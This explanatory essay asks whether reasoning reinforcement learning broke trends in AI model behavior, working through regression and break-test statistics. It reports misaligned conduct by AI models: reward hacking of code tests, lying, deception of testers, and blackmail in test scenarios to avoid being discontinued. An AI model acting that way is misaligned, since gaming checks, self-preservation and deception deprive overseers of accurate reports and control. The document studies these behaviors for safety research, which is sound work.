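# Reasoning reinforcement learning as a structural break in trends of AI model behavior

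## Reasoning training and what a structural break is

Reasoning reinforcement learning, or reasoning RL, is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check and rewards it for correct answers, which it usually gives after writing out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI released an early version of its first model trained this way in September 2024, and its main competitors released their own within months.

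Researchers were already measuring how often language models state falsehoods or cheat on tasks when developers changed how they train the models, so the measurements now span both periods. Some early reasoning models, notably OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave more false answers than their predecessors or cheated on programming tasks, which raised the suspicion that the older trends no longer applied. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, found growing evidence that reasoning models state more falsehoods, but also a dispute over whether this holds for models that go through the full modern training sequence. Whether one trend line can cover both periods is a statistical question, but answering it starts with what changed in the training.

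### From pretraining to reasoning RL

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) a little better. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, on which it built its first reasoning models, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

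Fine-tuning on human preferences turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on examples of requests paired with good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare alternative replies, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones people would prefer. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence as the conventional one.

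The score at that stage is an estimate of what people like. Reasoning RL replaces it with an automatic check of the model's answer. Suppose the model is asked "What is 17 × 6?" and told to reason first, then put its final answer in a box. A short program reads the box and gives a reward of 1 if it contains 102. Any other answer gets 0, including "I don't know", and nobody grades the reasoning. For programming problems, the check runs the model's code against a set of test cases.

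A reward of 1 or 0 changes the model through comparison with the rewards for other attempts at the same question. Guo and colleagues had the model attempt each question 16 times, subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so no attempt is weighted above another.

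DeepSeek ran this procedure on the base model, without fine-tuning it first, to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The instructions asked for reasoning before the answer but set no target for its length, yet the model's responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which it went back over its own steps.

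DeepSeek used a more varied training process for R1, the model it meant for general use. The company fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand example conversations, applied reasoning RL, and fine-tuned again on a mix of reasoning and ordinary material, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of RL combined checkable rewards with preference rewards. Hu and colleagues call the combination of supervised fine-tuning and RL the dominant recipe for reasoning models. So a reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in more than reasoning RL, and a comparison of the two reflects the combined effect of all the training changes.

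DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on R1's outputs. These count as reasoning models too, because the term covers any model that reasons at length before it answers and was trained either with reasoning RL or on the outputs of a model that was.

### Seven months of releases

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 followed on December 5. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on January 20, 2025, and OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on January 31. Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, and OpenAI released o3 on April 16. In *AI in 2025* (2025), Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI dates the start of extensive training for reasoning to o1-preview. Prompting models to write out their steps dates back to early 2022.

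Two other things changed during the same months. One was how much models reasoned at run time, when answering a user's question. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time on each problem. For o3, OpenAI (2025) raised both training compute and run-time reasoning by a further order of magnitude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a setting for how many tokens it could use for reasoning, and Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that its accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of that number.

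The other was the use of models as agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Anthropic credited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on several tests to extended reasoning and agent training together, and announced Claude Code, its programming agent, on the same day as the model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools. R1, by contrast, could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had applied little RL to software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

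The timing makes any jump hard to attribute. If a chart shows more cheating in spring 2025 than in spring 2024, the cause may be the checkable rewards, the longer reasoning, or the later models' access to files and tests they could tamper with. Agents also fall on both sides of the break. Gleave starts the history of useful coding agents with Devin, which entered private testing in March 2024, half a year before o1-preview. Devin solved about 14% of the tasks on a benchmark of software problems, and by late 2025 the best models solved 74%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps somewhat, because users can switch off its extended reasoning. Comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning at run time, but the model has had the reasoning training in both.

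### What the measurements count

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The hallucination rate on a factual test is the number of false answers divided by either the number of all questions or the number the model tried to answer, depending on the test. The two rates differ when a model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer, for example by writing "I don't know".

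Figures from OpenAI (2024) show how much a hallucination rate can depend on whether it is a share of all questions or only of those answered. The system card for o1 (the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and risks) includes results on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning RL, got 9% right and had a hallucination rate of 90%. The small reasoning model o1-mini got 7% right and had a hallucination rate of 60%. OpenAI did not list abstentions, but if both figures are shares of all questions, GPT-4o-mini left about 1% unanswered and o1-mini about 33%. As a share of all questions, hallucination fell by a third, but as a share of answered questions it only went from about 91% to about 90%. The drop came almost entirely from o1-mini answering less often, since it was hardly more reliable when it did answer.

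The larger models in the same card, by contrast, improved by either way of counting. GPT-4o answered 38% of all questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, while o1 answered 47% correctly and 44% incorrectly. As a share of questions answered, errors fell from about 62% to about 48%. A series that switches denominators partway through could therefore show a break even if the models' behavior had not changed.

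Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing what the grader intended. For example, a grader might ask for a program that gives the number of days in any month, but test it only on January and April. A program that returns 31 for January, 30 for April and nothing for any other month would pass, so even a perfectly checkable reward can go to a useless program. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* traced this sort of behavior to reinforcement learning.

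Checkable rewards were partly meant to prevent reward hacking. Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of R1's reasoning tasks because, in their experience, a model in large-scale training finds ways to score well on them without doing the task. For the same reason, they limited preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of RL. A fixed rule is harder to exploit, but it covers only what its author thought to check. Counting reward hacks also requires judging what the task's author wanted, which can't be determined from a test score alone, and the count depends on whether the task can be hacked at all.

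### The break equation

A structural break is a point in a series after which the relation under study has different parameters. With a straight-line trend, one equation can hold both sides of it:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *D*(*c* + *dt*)

Here *y* is the measurement, such as an error rate, and *t* is time, which may be a date or a release number. *D* is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The trend is therefore the line *a* + *bt* before the break and (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)*t* after it, so *c* shifts the level and *d* changes the slope.

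The values of these terms show what kind of break, if any, a series has. If *c* and *d* are both zero, there is no break, and a single line should be fitted to all the models (a pooled fit). If only *d* is zero, there is a level shift, meaning the series has moved up or down but continues at its old rate. If *d* is not zero, there is a slope change. In a temporary disturbance, *D* returns to 0 after a while and the old trend resumes.

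Researchers in medicine and education use the same model, which they call segmented regression, to judge whether an event such as a school closure altered a series. When time is counted from the start of the series, *c* is the gap between the two lines at time 0, which may be well before the break. The jump at the break is *c* + *dt*, where *t* is the time of the break. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, a survey of 153 studies of drug use, found 15 in which researchers had confused the two. The version of the equation in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* avoids this error by counting time in the slope-change term from the break, so that the level term is the jump.

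The equation has four unknowns. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives the minimum as two measurements on each side of the break, since a slope needs two points. Four points are enough to draw both lines but not to judge how well they describe the trends, because a line through two points always fits exactly.

### Eight releases and four forecasts

In an invented example, a developer releases eight models in succession, and the fifth is the first with reasoning RL. Their error rates on a fixed test are 20, 18, 16 and 14% for the first four models and 28, 27, 26 and 25% for the last four. The error rate falls by 2 percentage points per release among the first four and by 1 point per release among the last four, but it rises from 14% to 28% with the fifth model.

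In the equation, *a* is 22, *b* is −2, *c* is 11 and *d* is 1. Extending the earlier line to release 5 gives 12%. The actual figure is 28%, so the jump is 16 points, which is 11 + 5 × 1.

Now fit one line to all eight. The least-squares line, the one that makes the squared misses as small as possible, rises by about 1.45 points per release. It slopes upward through two groups of models that are each improving, simply because the second group sits higher than the first. Carried on to release 10, the possible fits give these forecasts:

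| Fit | Change per release | Forecast for release 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled line, all eight models | +1.45 | about 30% |
| Later line, releases 5 to 8 | −1 | 23% |
| Level shift with one shared slope | −1.5 | about 21% |
| Earlier line, releases 1 to 4 | −2 | 2% |

Each forecast depends on an assumption about the jump at release 5. The pooled line treats it as part of a continuing rise, and the later line treats it as a single, lasting step. The 2% forecast assumes that the jump was a disturbance that will have disappeared by release 10. That line shouldn't be extended much further, since it reaches zero at release 11 and then goes negative. Whether the break changed the slope or only the level makes a difference of only about 2 points to the forecast, compared with 7 for ignoring the break and 21 for assuming that the jump will disappear.

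In numbers this clean, it is easy to see that the pooled line fits badly. It gives 21% at release 4, where the true figure is 14%, and about 22% at release 5, where the true figure is 28%. Real series are noisier and often shorter, so breaks are hard to judge by eye, which is why formal tests for them exist. Even without noise, the choice of fit can change the sign of the trend. From the same eight numbers, one analyst can correctly calculate that errors are rising and another that they are falling. Anyone who forecasts the behavior of future models therefore has to decide first whether there was a break, or they will assume an answer without noticing when they choose a fit.

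## Three views on fitting one trend

The debate over which line to fit has mostly been about alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers and users intend. Participants rarely mention regression, but their arguments imply three statistical positions. The first is that models from before and after reasoning RL belong in two separate series. The second is that they form one series, which the first reasoning models temporarily disturbed. The third is that nobody should fit a trend to these measurements.

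### Two series

Reasoning RL changed what a model gets rewarded for. Under preference training, an honest "I don't know" can score well because some people prefer it to a confident mistake. Under an automatic check, a model with a 20% chance of guessing right gets an average reward of 0.2 per question for guessing and nothing for abstaining, so training favors guessing. Automatic checks also reward useless code that passes its tests. If incentives like these drive the behavior of reasoning models, error rates from 2023 reflect a different process and are a poor guide to the next release.

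Models can game preference training too, but that stage was short. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described both older fine-tuning stages as using little computing power. Checkable rewards, which Karpathy considered impossible to game, allow much longer optimization. By his account, developers moved computing power meant for pretraining into RL, and the models of 2025 were about as large as earlier ones but went through far longer RL runs.

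Karpathy was explaining capability, and the research group Epoch AI has also tested capability scores for a break. His argument doesn't automatically extend to behavior, because training can make a model better at mathematics without changing how often it invents facts. And if checkable rewards really were impossible to game, as Karpathy claimed, longer training on them would be no reason to expect more cheating.

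Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, comes closest to making a two-series argument about behavior. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that a fairly small amount of RL only brings out one of them. Enough RL on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long period, such as running a company, would instead build a coherent agent with long-term goals. Such an agent would have reason to acquire resources and power, and to behave well during training so that nobody changes its goals. Years of data on imitated characters would be little help in predicting what it does.

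Hubinger puts this break mostly in the future. In late 2025 he thought that models were still largely at the stage where RL brings out existing characters, because developers had done little training on long-term goals in the real world. He considered most current models pretty well aligned. His argument also depends on how long the tasks last, and competition mathematics problems are short, so o1 could belong with the older models. The case for dating the break to September 2024 has to rest on the incentives of checkable rewards, and Hubinger's argument supports it only indirectly.

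In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea of imitated characters into a general account of how AI assistants behave. They expect that massively expanding post-training (all training after pretraining) would make models less similar to their base models and allow goals to form that belong to no character. They cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches anything new. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch.

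Their account also provides a test of the two-series view. If reasoning RL had replaced the process behind models' behavior, a theory built on the old process should have begun to fail in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Marks and colleagues had not found such a failure. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure it, so it is only modest evidence against an early break.

The effect of RL might also grow with the amount of RL training. A comment on *the persona selection model* cites *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which RL begins to have a significant effect as RL compute overtakes pretraining compute. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, so such an effect would grow over several releases, and a change in slope would describe it better than a single jump at o1-preview.

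### One series with a temporary disturbance

In early 2025 Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote an internal memo saying he was getting nervous about the first models trained with large amounts of RL. o1 showed high rates of deception in tests, o3 lied a lot, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often hacked the test cases for its code. Most of the early models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were then the most deceptive yet, though Anthropic removed most of the deception before release. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the memo had not held up well.

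Leike changed his assessment because models behaved better even as RL kept growing. If RL inevitably made models deceptive, later models, which had more of it, should have been worse. But in Anthropic's automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in September 2025 than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Leike adds that OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

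The remedies were also simple. To stop models from taking harmful actions such as blackmail when working as agents, Anthropic added some supervised training data, RL prompts and synthetic data for its reward models. The measured rate of these actions fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Leike takes this as evidence that developers can manage the side effects of RL while they scale it up, though he says alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce.

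A model might score better only because it has learned to recognize tests. In response, Leike points out that Anthropic removed a dataset from the training of Opus 4.5 because it was making the model much more likely to notice that it was in a test. The resulting model noticed tests less often and behaved better. If good behavior had depended on recognizing tests, it should have become worse. Leike concludes that test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement, but says he can't speak for other companies' models.

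In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that models have become more aligned, on several measures, as they have become more capable. He draws this improvement as an "alignment line" and says his research aims to increase its slope. He calls the graphs fake because he drew them from intuition, with no data points. By alignment he roughly means following the intent of the instructions a model receives. A model that gives a confident answer without being confident, or finds a loophole instead of solving the task, counts as somewhat misaligned, so his line covers both hallucination and reward hacking.

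Barak also considers a possible break that he thinks did not happen. Preference training depends on people's ability to judge a model's replies, so alignment might have stopped improving once models outgrew reliable human supervision. Barak believes that models have arguably passed that point and that alignment is still improving. He therefore treats the trend as continuous across a change of method, though he says the improvement falls short of what higher-stakes uses demand.

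The choice of horizontal axis also affects whether a trend appears to break. Barak's later graphs, drawn in answer to readers, put capability on that axis, on a logarithmic scale, whereas the break equation in the previous section used time. Suppose false answers fall by 1 point for every 10 points a model gains on some capability score, and capability first rises by 10 points a year and then by 20. Plotted against time, the decline in false answers steepens from 1 point a year to 2, which is a slope change, but all the models lie on one line when plotted against capability. A break in capability can therefore produce an apparent break in behavior even if the relation between the two never changed.

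A more general argument for a single series is that training recipes have always changed. Developers have repeatedly added training stages and altered the data and model sizes. An analyst who starts a new series at every change soon has too few models to fit a trend. If eight releases used four recipes, two releases to each, every forecast would rest on just two models. A long trend is useful because it averages over such changes, and on this argument reasoning RL is one more of them. People who favor two series can answer that some changes are larger than others, and that the shift of computing power Karpathy describes is a reason to single this one out.

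A fall after a jump doesn't necessarily mean that the old trend has resumed, which weakens the case for a temporary disturbance. In the invented example from the previous section, the error rate jumps to 28% and then declines to 25% by release 8, when the old trend would have brought it to 6%. The models are improving, but their error rate is still 19 points above the old trend. Leike's audit comparison begins with models from May 2025, all of which had undergone substantial RL, so it shows that misbehavior was falling but not whether it had returned to the old trend.

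Newer results from OpenAI have the same gap. They start with o3, so they can't show whether o3 was a step back from its predecessors. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) scored OpenAI's models on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, using realistic conversations they wrote for the purpose. Scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025, and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026.

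Their experiment is more informative than the chart. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on ordinary RL data plus a small share of conversations that rewarded the beneficial traits, and compared it with models that had the same starting point and RL compute. The model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. So the effect of RL on behavior depends on what is rewarded, and more RL need not make behavior worse. The experiment supports Leike's claim that the early problems were fixable, but it does not show that checkable rewards are harmless on their own, since the improvement came from adding rewards of another kind.

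### No fitted trend

Leike's series of improving models consists of four Claude models released on three dates, and OpenAI's chart compares three models. Successive models from one company also share much of their data and methods, so these few observations are not independent. The tests change too, because a test on which every new model scores close to zero no longer distinguishes between them. When researchers write a harder test, its scores do not continue the old series.

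Developers also train against the misbehavior they can see. One reader replied to Barak's post that companies will keep doing this, so over time their models will look aligned whether or not they are. To illustrate the effect on a trend, suppose a model has ten ways of misbehaving, each of which appears in 20% of the situations where it could occur, and the developer's tests cover four. If the developer trains those four down to 1%, the measured rate falls from 20% to 1%, while the true average across all ten falls only to 12.4%. If researchers then discover the other six and add them to the test, the measured rate rises to 12.4% although the model has not changed. Both the decline and the rise depend on which misbehaviors people had noticed by a given date.

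Leike's account of the blackmail problem fits this description fairly well. Anthropic found a specific behavior, made data to address it, and saw the score drop to essentially zero. Leike considers this a successful repair, but training that worked only on situations like those in the test could produce the same drop. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, written under a pseudonym, describes two kinds of model that would pass a developer's tests without being aligned. One detects that it is being tested and deceives its testers, while the other has in effect memorized the tested cases as exceptions and still misbehaves elsewhere. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) likewise suspects that Anthropic describes its models more favorably than he would partly because it has overfit to its own metrics.

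The OpenAI experiment is some evidence against the memorization explanation. When Jagadeesh and colleagues drew the added conversations only from health, the model also improved on unrelated tests of reward hacking and deception, so this kind of training can evidently improve behavior in cases it doesn't cover. Other repairs may not work this way, and the experiment could detect improvement only on behaviors that already had a test.

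Several replies to Barak's post draw a related distinction between detected and actual misalignment. One compares testing to weighing a single iron atom on a scale from the 1600s, which would read zero mostly because it is too insensitive. Barak accepts that tests and monitoring miss things, but he thinks they put some limit on the gap between observed and actual alignment, and he gives weight to people's experience of using the models. His critic answers that ordinary use can miss the same problems.

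Another reader pointed out that if tests are this unreliable, the examples of bad behavior often cited by people who worry about AI should count for little as well. The critic answered that a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, as in a flu test, where a positive result shows that a person has that virus but a negative one doesn't rule out other infections. This seems right, and it means that doubts about testing weaken the case for a temporary disturbance more than the case for a break. If o3 lies in a test, the lie is real even if the test misses other behavior, whereas a later model's clean score is weaker evidence of good behavior. Rising rates are still open to the objection, however, because researchers who look harder for a behavior will find more of it.

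A flat series can also hide a change. In one reply, the frequency of scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, is the product of four factors: how strongly the model resists correction, whether it has misaligned goals, how often it evades the rules on its behavior, and how well it understands its strategic position. If the first three all reach 0.5 while the fourth is still 0.001, the product is 0.000125, or one case in 8,000, which most tests would miss. If the fourth factor then rises to 0.5, the rate becomes about 6%. A fitted trend would have shown almost nothing until then, and an analyst who saw the jump might look for a change of training method when only a single ability had improved. Barak was not sure he accepted this breakdown of scheming. A broader point in other replies is that good behavior in today's models is weak evidence about models that can outwit their testers.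 *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), by plex, takes its title from this distinction.

Finally, whether a trend looks straight or broken can depend on the choice of scale. When a reader asked Barak what the vertical axis of his graphs measured, he replied that he had been deliberately vague but would favor some kind of logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold gain in capability divides the probability of an error by a constant. Four releases with error rates of 16, 8, 4 and 2%, for example, form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because the rate halves each time. On a linear scale, a line through the first two falls by 8 percentage points per release and a line through the last two falls by 2, which looks like a change in slope. Four points give little basis for choosing between these descriptions, but their forecasts differ. At the next release, the line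 through the last two points reaches zero, while continued halving gives 1%.

### Where the views part

If reasoning RL broke the trend in September 2024, behavior should have changed at about that time and only in the models that had the training. A model released in 2025 without reasoning RL should still fall near the old trend line. If it falls with the reasoning models, the cause is more likely something that changed for both kinds of model, such as newer pretraining data or the growing use of models as agents. Hubinger's break would appear later, once developers train heavily on long tasks, so a smooth trend through 2025 would not be evidence against it.

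The views also differ on whether reasoning RL was the cause, and Leike's argument does not fully settle this. A finished model's misbehavior depends both on what RL adds and on what the developer's countermeasures remove. If RL adds 10 points more in one model than in the last, and countermeasures remove 15 points more, misbehavior falls by 5 points even though RL has become more harmful. To separate the two effects, researchers need either models that differ only in the training under study or a series of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Apollo Research and OpenAI together examined such a series of checkpoints.

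It also matters whether the change lasted. If later models have returned to the old trend line, older measurements are useful for forecasting again. If their rates are only falling from a higher level, the older measurements are not useful, at least without a correction for the jump. Finding out which is true requires scores on the same tests for later models and models from before September 2024. If countermeasures brought the rates down, any forecast from the old line also assumes that developers will keep up the effort and that it will keep working on more capable models.

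The objection to fitting any trend is about the evidence, so it could be right whether or not there was a break. A new test, kept from developers and run on models from both periods, would address much of the objection, because every model would be given the same questions and nobody would have trained against them. The number of models would still be small, and ordinary differences between releases could easily hide a break of a few percentage points.

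## Statistical tests for a break and their results on capability scores

Two lines always fit a series at least as well as one, so a better fit is evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than noise alone would produce. The most careful analyses of this kind use capability scores, which measure how well models do on tasks such as mathematics and programming and cover well over a hundred models.

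### The Chow test for a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series and adds up the squared distances between the line and the measurements. Call that sum *R*₁. Fitting a separate line on each side of the date and adding up the squared distances from both gives *R*₂. With *n* measurements, the test statistic is

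*F* = [(*R*₁ − *R*₂) / 2] / [*R*₂ / (*n* − 4)]

The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, since two lines have four parameters and one line has two. The denominator estimates the size of the noise, using the *n* − 4 degrees of freedom left after fitting four parameters. Without a break, the extra parameters only absorb noise and *F* tends to be small. For eight releases, *F* must exceed 6.94 to reach the 5% level, meaning a series with no break would produce a value that large only one time in 20.

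The eight invented releases in the first section, where the error rate jumped by 16 points, have an *R*₁ of about 117. The two lines pass through every point, so *R*₂ is zero and *F* is infinite. Suppose each error rate also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. On average, *R*₂ becomes 4 × 64 = 256, and *R*₁ becomes 117 + 6 × 64 = 501. These values give an *F* of about 1.9, far below 6.94. The jump is still in the data, but the test cannot distinguish it from noise. For the same calculation to give an *F* above 6.94, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 3 points.

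The test also assumes that the noise in each measurement is independent. This assumption fails for successive models from one developer, so several in a row may score above the line for the same reason, and the test will then report breaks too often.

### The smallest jump that eight releases can show

An analyst who assumes that the slope stayed the same has to estimate only one change, the jump. With eight evenly spaced releases, four on each side of the date, the standard error of the jump is 1.45 times the noise, or 11.6 points if the noise is 8 points. Fitting three parameters (intercept, slope and jump) leaves 5 degrees of freedom, so the estimated jump must be 2.57 standard errors from zero, or about 30 points, to reach the 5% level. A true jump of exactly 30 points would reach that level about half the time. The true jump would have to be about 41 points for an 80% chance of detection.

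Most of the difficulty comes from the trend. If the analyst knew that the series was flat apart from the jump, comparing the two averages would be enough, and a difference of about 14 points would count as significant. But when the later models have higher error rates, a rising line explains part of the difference as well as a jump does, and eight points do little to separate the two. More releases help, though slowly:

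| Releases, half on each side | Standard error of the jump | Smallest significant jump |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.6 points | about 30 points |
| 16 | 8.0 points | about 17 points |
| 32 | 5.7 points | about 12 points |

Slope changes are harder to detect. With eight releases and the same noise, the slope would have to change by about 14 points per release to be significant. An error rate that began falling that much faster would reach zero within a few releases, so a test on eight releases will almost never confirm a slope change in a behavior measured as a percentage.

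### Searching for the date

These thresholds hold only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the series. A series of eight releases has five possible break dates with at least two measurements on each side. If the five tests were independent, at least one would pass at the 5% level by chance in about 23% of series with no break. The tests use the same data, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

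In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the biggest *F* among all candidate dates has to be to indicate a break. For a long series without a time trend, and with two parameters free to change, searching the middle 70% of dates raises the 5% threshold from 3.0 to about 5.9. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks, whose number and dates the analyst estimates from the data. Both methods rely on approximations meant for long series. With a dozen models, an analyst does better to simulate many series without a break and count how often the search finds one.

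An analyst testing for a break in AI models could date it to September 2024, when o1-preview came out, to December 2024, when the full o1 appeared, or to the release of each developer's first reasoning model. Trying several of these dates and reporting the best one is also a search for the break date. Even September 2024 is not clearly a date fixed in advance, because people began asking about a break after they had seen o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet misbehave.

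The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, takes a different approach and charges each fit for its parameters. For a least-squares fit with *k* parameters and a sum of squared distances *R*, it is

BIC = *n* ln(*R*/*n*) + *k* ln(*n*)

BIC selects the fit with the lower value. With eight releases, the two extra parameters add 2 × ln(8), or about 4.2, to the BIC of the two-line fit, so BIC selects two lines only if *R*₁ is more than 1.68 times *R*₂. The Chow test requires a ratio of 4.47. Even with the break date fixed in advance, BIC would select two lines in about 35% of eight-release series that have no break, and in about 11% of such series with 17 points. It picks the more probable description when data are plentiful, but it is a lenient test for a short series.

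### A break before the first reasoning model

Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to look for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitting two lines that met at each date, and chose the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

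The best-fitting date for a break was April 8, 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. The record score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it. BIC fell from 50.4 for one line to 47.0 for two, and Epoch puts the evidence at 5.7 to 1 in favor of a break. Someone who had thought one line four times as likely as two would now only slightly favor two. When Epoch resampled the 17 points, two lines had a lower BIC than one about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before o1-preview's release. Epoch did not compare the two-line fit with smoothly accelerating growth.

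METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. An independent analyst fitted the logarithm of METR's horizons for record-setting models and found that BIC also favored a break. The analyst then refitted the lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models. The median break date was late April 2024 (2024.31), and 95% of the break dates fell before the middle of May.

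If that date is right, o1-preview cannot have started the faster trend, which already included several models that did not reason at length. But these percentiles understate the uncertainty in the date, since every refit reused 80% of the same few models. Epoch placed the break in METR's horizons six months later, in October 2024, using much the same measurements.

In replies to the reanalysis, some readers argued that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards may have come before long reasoning. They pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which was unusually good at software engineering for a model that answered directly. METR's measurements give this some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 19 minutes, compared with 7 for GPT-4 Turbo two months earlier and 22 for o1-preview three months later. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October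 2024. The error margins are wide, and these readers are guessing from the model's results that Anthropic was already using this kind of training. If they are right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with reasoning RL's incentives but without long chains of reasoning, and counting it as an ordinary pre-break model puts part of the change on the wrong side of the break.

Another reader suggested fitting separate lines to models with and without long reasoning, regardless of release date. The analyst did so, including models that had not set records, and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was responsible after all. Separate lines have an advantage over a single break date because developers kept releasing models without long reasoning for months after o1-preview, and a break date would put those models on the new trend.

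### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the split by type against seven other descriptions. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each:

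| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | *a* + *bt*, fitted separately to each type | a jump and a change of slope are both possible |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break, as BIC prefers | a break at a date taken from the data |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | very gradual acceleration |
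| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | acceleration set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | growth without limit by a fixed date |

Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation, which judges each curve by how well it predicts data not used to fit it. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and compared the forecasts with all later data. It then repeated this to the end of the series, adding one observation at a time. The main score was the typical error over the following six months, which Epoch had chosen in advance. A curve that bends to follow noise usually forecasts badly, so this method penalizes needless complexity without a formula like BIC's.

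Epoch also checked whether the ranking depended on how it prepared the data. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more gave the record a value for every day, so that periods with many releases would not count for more. Epoch then dropped single observations, or blocks of days, to see which other curves could rank first. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

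Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models scored higher and improved two to three times as fast, so both the level and the slope in the break equation changed. On any one of these measures, however, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up abruptly. Epoch says it cannot give a precise growth rate.

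WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent RL at such conditions. Epoch also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

Epoch adds two caveats that matter for any claim about cause. Its "reasoning" label covers several changes that arrived within the same few months. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train on these tasks directly. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up.

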